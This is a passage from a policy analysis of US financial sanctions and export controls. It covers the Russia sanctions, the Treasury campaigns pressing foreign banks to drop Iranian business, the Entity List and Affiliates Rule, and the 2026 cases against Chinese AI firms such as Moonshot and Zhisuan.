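They also argue that mild measures kept the allies together. The EU needs all its members to agree on sanctions, and several relied on Russian gas. If Washington had blocked Gazprombank, some of these governments might have refused to follow. By 12 September 2014, the EU had limits on debt and oil technology that closely resembled the American ones. However, the missile that brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine may have done more to unite the allies than the mildness of the sanctions did. It killed 298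 people, most of them from EU countries, and the EU adopted its first sectoral sanctions two weeks later.

Treasury used some of its remaining room to escalate on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest banks and almost 90 financial subsidiaries, according to GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025). Treasury blocked VTB immediately, but first ordered American banks to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts and stop processing its payments by 26 March, a date the Federal Register (2022) confirms, and then blocked Sberbank in April. It also returned to restricting debt and equity. ArentFox Schiff's *Debt and Equity Sanctions Against Major State-Owned and Private Russian Entities* describes a 14-day maturity limit on new debt and a ban on new shares for 13 entities, several of which were already subject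 to the 2014 directives.

The threat of sanctions was real and the allies joined in, but it did not prevent the invasion. Nobody can know whether Russia would have gone further in 2014 without the threat, or whether harsher sanctions then would have stopped the later war.

Critics reply that Russia had eight years to prepare. Blocking its banks might have hurt more in 2014, because oil prices were crashing and Russia had less experience of sanctions. By 2022 its central bank had built up large reserves, and the country had its own card-payment system. Experts interviewed by GAO said that Russia had limited the economic effect of sanctions by anticipating and adapting to them.

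GAO tried to measure that effect by estimating how Russia's economy would have grown without the war. It based the estimate on a weighted mix of six countries, including Poland, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, whose combined economies resembled Russia's from 2017 to 2021. Russia's growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than the estimate. In 2023 and 2024 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

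The 6-point loss suggests that Russia's preparations did not make it immune, and a return to normal growth would not by itself recover the output lost in 2022. But GAO could not separate the effects of sanctions from those of the war, technology controls and other events that year. High military spending may also have raised later growth figures, since building tanks adds to national output without raising living standards.

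One weakness in Russia's preparations was that it kept much of its reserves in Western countries, which froze them within days of the invasion. Substitutes that Russia controlled at home, such as its card system, proved more dependable than the money it held abroad.

A stronger criticism is that the West made poor use of the same eight years. Between September 2014 and February 2022, the main limit on lending to Russian state banks tightened only from 30 days to 14, and even that took an act of Congress. Europe kept buying large quantities of Russian energy. When Treasury blocked major banks, it still had to allow energy payments. OFAC did not replace the licence for these payments with a wind-down licence until January 2025, with an end date of 12 March. The same fear of a price shock led the United States and its allies to cap the price of Russian oil in December 2022 instead of trying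 to stop the exports.

Gazprombank, one of the first two banks on the 2014 list, stayed off the SDN List until November 2024. In January 2025 Treasury made operating in the energy sector a ground for blocking, according to Mondaq, and in October, more than three years after the invasion began, it blocked Rosneft and Lukoil. Holding measures in reserve makes sense if a government is willing to use them and works in the meantime to reduce the harm they will do at home, but neither happened quickly enough here.

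Treasury also had no agreed way to tell when to tighten sanctions. GAO found in 2025 that none of the main agencies had set measurable targets for its Russia sanctions, such as a percentage fall in oil revenue. OFAC has a division of economists, but a senior official told GAO that it had no systematic method for assessing sanctions programmes. Treasury officials pointed out that trade data can be missing and commodity markets are volatile. These are real obstacles, but without a target, officials cannot tell whether a 30-day limit is working or should be cut to 14 days.

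Some dependence remains. In June 2026 OFAC was still licensing uranium purchases and other civil nuclear dealings with certain sanctioned Russian entities, for projects that had begun by 21 November 2024.

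## Persuading foreign banks to cut ties

Treasury could put pressure on Russian banks in 2014 because they borrowed heavily from Americans. It lacked this leverage over Iran because President Clinton had banned almost all American trade with the country in 1995, as OFAC's *Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2006) recounts. But banks in Europe, Asia and the Gulf still held accounts for Iranian banks and financed Iranian imports. Their own laws mostly allowed this, and OFAC could not order them to stop, so from 2006 Treasury tried to persuade them.

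### Bank Saderat and the U-turn

Iranian banks could not hold accounts in the United States, but they could still use dollars through an exception called the U-turn. A Japanese refinery buying Iranian oil, for example, could have its bank in Tokyo send dollars to a bank in New York, which could pass them on to a London bank where the seller's Iranian bank had an account. This was legal because the payment entered and left the United States through non-Iranian foreign banks.

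On 8 September 2006 Treasury closed the U-turn route to Bank Saderat, an Iranian state bank with about 3,400 branches. Levey (2006) said in *Remarks by Under Secretary Stuart Levey on the Treasury's New Security Role* that since 2001 Iran had sent $50 million through Saderat to an organisation controlled by Hezbollah. His estimates of how much the bank helped move to terrorist groups each year varied. ICC (2006) quotes him as saying "hundreds of millions of dollars", but his *Prepared Remarks of Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence Stuart Levey*, from when Treasury ended the U-turn for all Iranian banks in November 2008, put it at "millions of dollars every year".

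### What Treasury told the bankers

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, who had run Goldman Sachs until that summer, opened the campaign in Singapore that autumn. He met executives of major banks from Europe, the Middle East and Asia during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Levey and other officials then visited banks abroad, bringing the list of Iranian companies Treasury had sanctioned and information the government had cleared for release.

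The Treasury's most useful evidence concerned the banks' own payments. In *Testimony of Stuart Levey* (2007), Levey said that Iranian banks, including the central bank, were asking other banks to remove their names from dollar transactions. Without the names, screening software in New York could not detect the Iranian banks' involvement, and the New York bank could not tell whether a payment was a lawful U-turn or was meant for a missile supplier. Iran also bought technology through front companies, so a European bank could not be sure what it was financing. Euromoney's *America's allegations against Iranian institutions* reports that Iranian banks rejected the American charges.

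Levey told bankers that keeping a few Iranian customers was not worth the risk of bad publicity, or of regulatory action that could hurt their business with the United States. A bank with a large New York branch and a small Iranian business could accept that argument even if it doubted half of the evidence.

Diplomacy gave the warnings more weight. In December 2006 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737, which required every state to freeze the assets of named people and firms in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Treasury blocked Bank Sepah in January 2007, accusing it of financing two missile firms on the UN list, and the Council added Sepah to its own list in March. European banks then had a legal duty to freeze Sepah's money, so their break with that bank is weak evidence of persuasion. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against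 money laundering, issued its first warning about Iran in October 2007 and had issued six by October 2009.

### How many banks left

By March 2007, Treasury officials had met more than 40 banks. In 2011 Levey's successor, David Cohen, said he and his colleagues had met banks, regulators and officials in nearly 50 countries, according to Iran Times' *Sanctions enforcer says he travels globe to twist arms*. These figures measure effort, and outsiders cannot check them without a list of the meetings.

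The claims about departures are vaguer. In *Minimizing Potential Threats from Iran*, his October 2009 testimony to senators, Levey said that "most of the world's major banks" had cut off or significantly scaled back their Iranian business. He did not list them or separate banks that had closed every account from those that merely lent less. A text reposted by Diario Judío puts the number of institutions that had left or cut back at over 80, but that was not a Treasury figure and it also combines the two groups. In his 2006 speech, Levey did name three banks, saying that UBS had ended all dealings with Iran and that HSBC and Credit Suisse had limited theirs.

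Lending figures are better evidence because they do not depend on what banks told Treasury. Levey said that foreign credit to Iran fell 18 percent between September 2006 and September 2008, while credit to the Middle East as a whole rose 86 percent. High oil prices may have reduced Iran's need to borrow, but they also enriched its Gulf neighbours. Something specific to Iran was evidently deterring lenders, though the figures do not show whether it was Treasury's campaign or Iran's own behaviour.

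### From persuasion to threat

Some foreign banks kept their ties to Iranian banks. In June 2010 Congress passed the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA), and President Obama signed it on 1 July. The act let Treasury make American banks close the correspondent accounts of any foreign bank that knowingly handled significant business for sanctioned Iranian banks. The U.S. Treasury said in 2011 that foreign banks had to choose between access to the American financial system and business with sanctioned Iranian banks.

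Treasury said the choice was simple for the overwhelming majority of banks, and that those with risky relationships quickly ended them. If so, many of these relationships had still been in place after four years of meetings.

Treasury first used the new power in July 2012, against the Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq. Elaf cut its Iranian ties, and Treasury lifted the sanction the following May. Kunlun, which belongs to China's state oil company, CNPC, kept doing business with Iran. It had a steady business handling payments for Iranian oil, which did not require an account in New York. Treasury did not block Kunlun's property, and The Maritime Executive's *US Treasury Says Sanctions on Iran's Bankers Are Coming Soon* (2026) still lists it among Iran's most important counterparties. In effect, China had a specialised bank that could bear the sanctions while its large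 banks kept their dollar accounts.

### Why the banks left

UBS, HSBC and Credit Suisse had pulled back from Iran before Treasury's campaign began, so Levey's visits cannot explain why they did. The banks called these business decisions. Iran had become a riskier borrower by then, and in early 2006 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raised its risk rating for Iran. The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme had also reached the Security Council.

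Levey told senators in March 2007 that a number of banks had stopped Iranian business in dollars but carried on in other currencies. Ordinary commercial risk does not explain this, because a loan to a shaky borrower is just as risky in euros, and a terrorist group can spend euros too. The main difference is that a dollar payment goes through New York and exposes the bank to American penalties. Levey was unsure whether these banks were moving toward ending their Iranian business altogether.

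Banks had reason to fear such penalties. The Federal Reserve had fined UBS $100 million in 2004 for supplying dollar banknotes to Iran and other sanctioned countries, and in December 2005 American regulators fined the Dutch bank ABN AMRO $80 million, partly over payments that hid Iranian names. Credit Suisse and HSBC had handled similar payments. Credit Suisse settled with the American authorities for $536 million in 2009, and HSBC for $1.9 billion in 2012, though much of HSBC's penalty concerned drug money. Those settlements came too late to explain the exits of 2006, but a bank's lawyers usually know about a problem years before the public does, so both banks may already have known about their payments by then.

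Concern for reputation is harder to separate from fear of penalties, because a penalty for helping Iran also damages a bank's reputation. OFAC's director cited both motives in September 2006, along with a wish not to deal with terrorists, according to Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism and Financial Institutions*. The order of events best fits banks' fear of losing their American business, while Iran's conduct made their Iranian business less profitable. Treasury's evidence probably sped up the later departures, since a bank that had heard it could no longer claim ignorance to prosecutors. Kunlun also fits this account, because it had heard the same warnings as other banks but had much less to lose in New York.

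### The attempt to bring the banks back

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. When the relief took effect in January 2016, the United States lifted its nuclear-related secondary sanctions and took many Iranian banks off the SDN List. It kept its own embargo and the ban on U-turns. A French bank could now lend to an Iranian factory in euros, but it could still face a penalty if one of the factory's payments went through New York.

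Iran complained that large banks were staying away. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London and told them they were free to do lawful business with Iran if they made the usual checks. Levey, who had become chief legal officer of HSBC, replied in *The Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing any new business involving Iran. Kerry could not promise that a prosecutor would overlook a mistake, and HSBC was then under a deferred prosecution agreement, which let American prosecutors revive the criminal case against it if it broke the rules again. BNP Paribas had pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay almost $9 billion over payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

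Treasury's old arguments now worked against the administration. Dubowitz (2016), in *Testimony of Mark Dubowitz before the Senate Committee on Banking*, accused Iran of trying to "legitimize its financial sector" without giving up the conduct that had made it suspect. He was a prominent critic of the deal, but Levey had said much the same for years. Treasury had told banks that they could never be sure who was behind an Iranian customer, and an agreement about centrifuges did not change that. The Financial Action Task Force also kept Iran on its list of high-risk countries.

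A few smaller banks returned to Iran. Austria's Oberbank signed an agreement in 2017 to finance projects there, then withdrew in 2018 after President Trump left the deal and announced that the sanctions would return. The banks that had stayed away were right about the political risk. A government that offers sanctions relief therefore has to convince banks as well as the other government. It would need to settle in advance which payments are safe, who can still prosecute, and how much time banks would get to leave if the deal collapsed.

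### Operation Economic Outcast

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In April, Treasury sent warning letters to banks in China, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Oman, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin's Operation Epic Fury takes aim at banks handling Iranian money*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said two Chinese banks had received letters and could face secondary sanctions if Treasury proved that Iranian money was flowing through their accounts, according to Business Standard's *Will impose secondary sanctions if Iranian funds flow through China* (2026).

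On 24 August, two months after the two presidents signed a memorandum promising an end to sanctions, Treasury launched a much larger campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. It aimed to make Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz and accept a lasting peace, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026). OFAC sanctioned nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and suspended five general licences, including one that had let Iranians abroad send money to their families.

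OFAC also extended an existing executive order to Iran's aviation, digital asset, gold, shipping and technology sectors. The Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting "Operation Economic Outcast" To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026) explains that this lets OFAC sanction anyone, anywhere, who operates in one of these sectors or knowingly takes part in certain significant transactions connected with it, but blocks nobody automatically. In September OFAC adopted a policy of refusing applications for Iran licences by default. OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) describes exceptions, including for risks to life or the environment.

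Bessent combined the threat with time to comply. Shafaq News' *US Treasury launches "unprecedented" campaign against Iran* (2026) reported that he promised countries deadlines for ending particular activities, including a deadline for closing Iranian banks' foreign branches. Asked about delaying penalties, he replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Treasury had hardened its tone by 5 October, when it warned that foreign banks still dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks could become targets at any time "without advance notification", as quoted in The Korea Times' *US warns foreign financial institutions not to do business with Iran* (2026).

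The main early target was Banque Misr UAE, the five Emirati branches of an Egyptian state bank. On 28 August FinCEN proposed to bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for them. It relied on section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which applies to foreign banks "of primary money laundering concern". The section also offers four milder measures, mostly extra record-keeping and reporting. FinCEN rejected them because front companies are built to hide their owners, according to The National Law Review's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026).

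The National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes to Designate Banque Misr UAE* reports that Banque Misr's UAE branches handled $1.8 billion for 103 companies between 2024 and 2026, which FinCEN traced to Iranian networks. The branches had $6.4 billion in assets and held accounts at three American institutions. American Banker points out that FinCEN calls the companies only "potential" fronts and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

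Unlike an OFAC listing, a section 311 proposal freezes nothing and binds nobody until FinCEN has taken comments and issued a final rule, but it can still do great damage. In 2005, a similar proposal against Banco Delta Asia, a small Macau bank that served North Korea, started a run by depositors within days. In November 2026, The Legal 500 still described the Banque Misr measure as a proposal.

### Whether banks have changed since August

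The UAE's central bank ordered an urgent investigation of Banque Misr's branches within two days, according to The National's *UAE Central Bank orders urgent probe into Banque Misr branches* (2026). Africa Intelligence's *Banque Misr races to avert US blacklisting over Iran-linked transactions* (2026) reported that the bank sent financiers and diplomats to lobby against the measure and sought help from Gulf allies. The bank clearly took the threat seriously, but its lobbying is not evidence that it stopped the payments.

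On 23 September the UAE's central bank barred the local branches of Iran's Bank Melli from all transactions with Iran. This was a real change for a country that had long been one of Iran's main routes to the world economy. Treasury had sanctioned the manager of Melli's Dubai branch a month earlier, but The Times of Israel's *UAE central bank sanctions local branches of Iran's Bank Melli* described the connection with the American sanctions as unclear. The UAE may instead have been responding to Iran's attacks on it during the war, and it had already announced a halt to trade and financial exchanges with Iran in August. The central bank cited breaches of Emirati law.

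There is much less public evidence of banks cutting ties with Iran on their own than there was in 2006, when Levey could name three. In its announcement of 23 November, reproduced in Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks* (2026), Treasury claims that Iran's secret bankers are increasingly failing to bring export earnings home. It also says that billions of dollars still move through thousands of front companies, most notably in Dubai and Hong Kong. Even if earnings have fallen as Treasury says, the American naval blockade could account for much of the drop.

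Persuading banks is also harder than it was twenty years ago. In 2006, a bank knew which of its accounts belonged to Iranian banks and could close them after one meeting with Levey. Today a bank in Dubai may hold an account for a building-materials company without knowing that the company works for an Iranian exchange house. Threatening the bank will not help much unless Treasury can also tell it which customers to investigate.

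China is the other difficulty. The National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions* counts nine OFAC designations of foreign banks, exchange houses and similar firms in the first six weeks, all in Turkey, the UAE, Lebanon, Russia and Iran. OFAC added a bank in Iraq on 15 October, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Targets Iranian Financial And Charity Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). Jim Mullinax, a former State Department sanctions official, told RFE that China would probably retaliate if Treasury punished a Chinese bank, depending on the bank's size, and that other countries would not cooperate if China refused. The large Chinese banks need dollars far more than Kunlun does, so the threat ought to work on them, but carrying it out would also hurt the American banks and companies that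 deal with them.

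## Combining financial sanctions with export controls in technology cases

Banks can refuse to process payments for missile parts, but they don't handle the parts. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may receive controlled American goods only under an export licence. In a technology case, officials can therefore block the goods, the payments or both.

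### When to stop the goods and when to stop the money

Export controls work best on things that few countries can make. Most of the best AI chips are American designs, so a company that loses access to them has to settle for something worse. Simple electronics are harder to control, and Commerce officials told GAO that Russia can get lower-level technology more easily because more foreign suppliers sell it. If a dozen countries make a part, blocking the payment may be easier than blocking the shipment, because the seller still wants to be paid and the seller's bank probably wants to keep its dollar account.

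Financial sanctions also suit cases where no goods cross a border. A thief can upload a trade secret, and Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor as saying that you "can't stop software at the border". Blocking a company that uses stolen code can scare off investors and customers, though it will not get the code back.

Combining financial sanctions with export controls is useful against a procurement network, which can replace a listed supplier within days but still has to pay the new one. However, blocking a company also stops lawful business with it. Commerce put the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but OFAC did not block it, so foreign phone companies could keep paying Huawei in dollars for equipment they already used.

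Commerce can also control goods by destination. In November 2026 it restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). With a rule like this, investigators don't have to find every front company, but honest data centres in those countries have to apply too.

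### The two lists compared

| | SDN List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OFAC or the State Department | A committee of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with Treasury where appropriate |
| Legal effect | Freezes property and bans almost all dealings with US persons | Requires a licence for goods and technology under US export rules, but leaves payments and loans legal |
| Evidence | Reason to believe that the target meets a criterion in an order or statute | Reasonable belief that the party is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved |
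| Licences | OFAC grants general and specific licences | Commerce decides case by case, often with a presumption of denial |
| Reach | Follows US persons and dollar payments | Follows the item, even when a foreigner resells it |
| Unlisted subsidiaries | Blocked under the 50 percent rule | Outside the listing, while Commerce's own ownership rule is suspended |
| Removal | Petition to OFAC, or a lawsuit | Request to the committee, which must agree unanimously |

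The Entity List standard lets officials act on a risk before anything has gone wrong. On 23 November 2026 Commerce listed Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and six other firms in South-East Asia. It cited a "significant risk" that they are or could become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not say that a diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Acting early is sensible for chips, because nobody can recall them once they reach the wrong data centre. But a company can hardly disprove a risk. The Chinese technology group Alibaba, which owns one of the seven firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, told The Business Times (*US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*) that Apex had never diverted controlled chips. Even if that is true, it does not rule out a later diversion.

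It can be hard to work out which goods an Entity List entry covers. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and US export rules cover foreign-made goods only if they depend on American technology in certain ways. Commerce left out of the Megaspeed entry a footnote that would have extended the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would therefore have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Commerce also rejects McGuire's reading. Commerce is probably right about the best chips, but an exporter needs a specialist lawyer to be sure. The SDN List is easier to apply because a bank clerk who finds a name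 on it knows what to do.

Both kinds of listing can be reversed in principle. OFAC can release a frozen account with interest. Commerce can reopen sales to a company, but by then the company may have found another supplier or learned to make the part itself. An Entity List entry is also harder to challenge in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law under which people sue OFAC. Alibaba won a ruling in October 2026 against restrictions that followed from a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state outlet. Alibaba will find the Apex case more difficult.

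### Priority goods and alerts to banks

Washington's largest combined use of financial sanctions and export controls has been against Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By January 2025, Treasury and the State Department had sanctioned over 6,000 people and entities, and Commerce had added more than 900 foreign supporters of the Russian military to its export restriction list.

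Nobody could check every shipment to Russia and its neighbours, so the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up a Common High Priority List of the goods Russia most wanted for weapons. The list has 50 customs codes in four tiers, and the top tier covers integrated circuits such as processors and memory chips. Customs officers in different countries, and banks that have the invoice, can all look for the same codes.

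FinCEN and Commerce issued joint alerts to banks in June 2022 and May 2023. The alerts described warning signs, such as a new customer that trades in priority goods and was founded in a third country after the invasion of Ukraine. They also gave banks a search term to include in their suspicious activity reports, so that export investigators could find the relevant reports among millions.

Banks are not well placed to follow the alerts. Specialists interviewed by GAO said that banks understand sanctions better than export controls and see the payment rather than the item. A bank that issues a letter of credit may get an invoice listing the goods, but a New York correspondent bank may see only two company names and an amount.

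### The order of December 2023

On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which let Treasury restrict a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in the United States or block the bank altogether. A bank risked these penalties if it handled a significant transaction for anyone sanctioned for operating in Russia's technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors, or any significant transaction or service involving Russia's military-industrial base.

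The order used banks' need for dollars to enforce a ban on goods. A chip dealer in Hong Kong might ignore Commerce's rules, but his bank did not want to lose its account in New York. The order was also stricter than the 2010 law on Iran, which applied only to banks that knowingly did the forbidden business. A bank in Istanbul could now face sanctions even if it did not know that its customer was shipping chips to a Russian arms factory.

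In June 2024, OFAC widened its definition of the military-industrial base to cover everyone blocked under the main Russia order, including Sberbank and VTB. This made it easier for banks to avoid the threatened sanctions, since they could check a list of names instead of judging what each Russian customer made. It also gave them a reason to refuse customers who had nothing to do with weapons.

Russian importers complained in 2024 that Chinese and Turkish banks were delaying or refusing their payments, which suggests that the threat had some effect. The size of that effect is hard to measure because GAO's trade figures for priority goods stop at the end of 2023, nine days after Biden signed the order. In January 2025 OFAC blocked Keremet, a Kyrgyz bank that it accused of helping a sanctioned Russian bank, but it did not sanction any large Chinese banks.

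### What the auditors found

GAO's September 2025 audit found that export controls had hindered Russia but not stopped it. Adjusted for inflation, reported exports of priority goods to Russia fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023. The rise came from the two lower tiers of priority goods. Exports in the top two tiers, which concern Commerce most, fell again that year.

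These figures could be misleading in either direction. Russia was paying more than twice as much on average for microelectronics as before the invasion, so each dollar may have bought fewer chips. But the totals miss goods that traders declared as bound for Kazakhstan and then sent on to Russia. Commerce found that Central Asian countries' exports of controlled products to Russia rose sharply after the invasion, which may be a sign of such rerouting.

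Commerce also estimated that Russia imported $5 billion less in critical goods in 2023 than it wanted to. That shortfall is large compared with the $8.2 billion, but the estimate depends on a guess about what Russia would have bought.

China was the main route around the controls, accounting for nearly 80 percent of exports of priority goods to Russia after the invasion. By January 2024, Chinese intermediaries had supplied over $2.3 billion in goods made by the United States and its partners. Some of GAO's specialists said that when the government sanctions one intermediary, others take its place.

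Russia also got around the oil price cap, which let Western shippers and insurers handle Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The share of Russia's crude exports under the cap fell from 83 percent in October 2022 to about 30 percent in December 2023, as Russia moved its oil to a "shadow fleet" of tankers with hidden owners and often dubious insurance. Western control over shipping and insurance weakened once Russia found other suppliers, as had happened with chips.

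GAO could not judge whether this was good enough because the agencies had never set measurable targets. Commerce, for example, had calculated how much the controls raised Russia's costs but had not said how much it wanted them to rise. GAO suggested aiming for a specific fall in imports of priority goods. The State Department objected to "narrow, fixed, and measurable outcomes" because it said sanctions have to be flexible. Commerce accepted the recommendation but warned against following a target too rigidly. Commerce had first concentrated on electronics, then widened its focus when it learned that other items were reaching the battlefield.

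That example is a weak argument against setting targets. An agency can change a target when it learns something new, as GAO acknowledged, and Commerce noticed the shift only because someone was measuring. Some of that measurement has since stopped, because by May 2025 the State Department's chief economist no longer had the staff to analyse the Russia controls.

### The Affiliates Rule

Russia's suppliers used unrelated middlemen, but a listed company could also evade export controls through its own subsidiaries. Commerce put Inspur, China's largest server maker, on the Entity List in 2023. It did not add six of Inspur's subsidiaries until March 2025, and some of them had helped the parent get around the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, sanctions on Inspur would have covered any majority-owned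 subsidiary from the first day.

In September 2025 Commerce adopted a similar test, the Affiliates Rule. It covers a foreign company if 50 percent or more of it is owned by parties on the Entity List, parties on a separate list of military end users, or certain people on the SDN List. Like OFAC's rule, it adds these owners' stakes together and ignores control, but it leaves out American companies, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains.

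If a company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest set applies to the whole company, even if the owner subject to it has the smaller stake. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Exporters could no longer rely on the government's lists of names alone and would have to research who owns their customers.

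The rule was in force for about six weeks. In a trade truce agreed in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the United States suspended it for a year, and China suspended export restrictions on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments later extended the truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the rule's suspension until 10 January 2027, without giving a reason.

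### What a traded control is worth

There is a good case for the bargain. American factories needed the rare earths, and the other side has no reason to offer anything if a government will never lift its controls. OFAC has also negotiated removals from its sanctions list, as it did with Rusal.

But Rusal had to make changes that addressed the reason for its listing, while the Chinese companies that gained from the truce did not have to change anything. Commerce considers them a security risk, yet their unlisted subsidiaries can again buy goods that the parents cannot. Beijing has reason to conclude that it can get a security control lifted by withholding something unrelated, and to keep the rare-earth restrictions ready for next time.

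The suspension also benefited exporters who had not prepared. A company that paid for ownership research in October 2025 soon had much less legal need for it, while a competitor that waited saved the money. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters to prepare anyway, because Commerce can bring the rule back without further notice. Some exporters will follow this advice, but each extension makes it easier to ignore.

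Commerce may also have held back on new listings. It added more than 120 Chinese entries to the Entity List in 2025, according to Mondaq's *2025*, a review of trade measures involving China. It then added no one from October 2025 until it listed the Megaspeed group in November 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. The timing fits the truce but does not prove that the truce caused the pause. The Megaspeed listing shows that Commerce will still act during the truce, at least against companies outside China.

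### The threat against Moonshot

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, of building its Kimi K3 model with American technology, partly through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also said that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used computing power in Thailand, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies that illegally copied American AI could be sanctioned or added to the Entity List.

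The public evidence was thin at first. Researchers pointed out that the government had shown no proof of distillation (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House (Stan 2026, *White House*).

In September Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published more detail. It said Moonshot had secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude, including one batch of nearly 300,000, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry said accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures.

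Anthropic can see who uses its accounts, so it has fairly good evidence that the questions reached Claude. However, it competes with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot check its records. It can only infer that Moonshot trained a model on the answers. The questions also went mainly to Anthropic's Opus model, whereas the White House had accused Moonshot of copying Fable, another Anthropic model.

The two accusations call for different tools. An Entity List entry could make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips, but it would do little about distillation, since Anthropic already bars users in China and Moonshot allegedly used false accounts to get access. Financial sanctions might be a stronger threat, because Moonshot was planning a funding round at a reported valuation of about $50 billion and then a Hong Kong stock listing. Yet Moonshot was not among the companies the State Department sanctioned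 in October or Commerce listed in November.

### Zhisuan and its alleged investor

The State Department's October case began with the criminal conviction of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI systems while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026, and he received a one-year sentence in September. His lawyers had argued that the papers were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors had not shown he meant to use them to help his company or China.

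On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding had founded, along with the venture capital firm MiraclePlus and three affiliates. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The act covers foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, and those who give significant support to the theft, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. The government must impose at least five of the act's twelve penalties on a company that it covers. These include blocking and a place on the Entity List, so officials can use one finding to stop both money and goods.

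The State Department says Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems when he applied to MiraclePlus's start-up programme. Its fact sheet, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *US Blacklists Sam Altman's Old Y Combinator China Pick* (2026), says MiraclePlus provided seed capital for a stake in Zhisuan. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, MiraclePlus denies investing and says it had no warning and is trying to get the sanctions lifted.

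The case against Zhisuan is much stronger than the one against MiraclePlus, because a court has examined Ding's theft but none has ruled on the alleged investment. Company registration papers or a bank transfer could settle whether the investment happened. Officials would still have to show that MiraclePlus supported the theft itself, and not just a young company whose founder was later found to have committed it.

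MiraclePlus usually pays $300,000 for 7 percent of a company, according to Freedom Bunker. A stake that small would not cause a start-up to be blocked under the 50 percent rule, even if MiraclePlus were blocked. SiliconFlow and AgiBot, two companies it has backed, are considering share sales in Hong Kong. American investors may still want to know how much of the money would go to MiraclePlus.

### Where the agencies fall out of step

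On 30 October 2024, three departments acted together against Russia's suppliers. The State Department sanctioned more than 80 people and companies, Treasury sanctioned more than 270, and Commerce added 40 names to the Entity List. A supplier that lost access to its bank could not simply order the same goods through a company that Commerce had not listed.

The Megaspeed case went much more slowly. American investigators opened it in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce took another 17 months to list Megaspeed. The Justice Department had taken charge of a criminal investigation, and prosecutors sometimes want other agencies to wait so that suspects are not warned. But Megaspeed had presumably already noticed that Nvidia had stopped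 selling to it.

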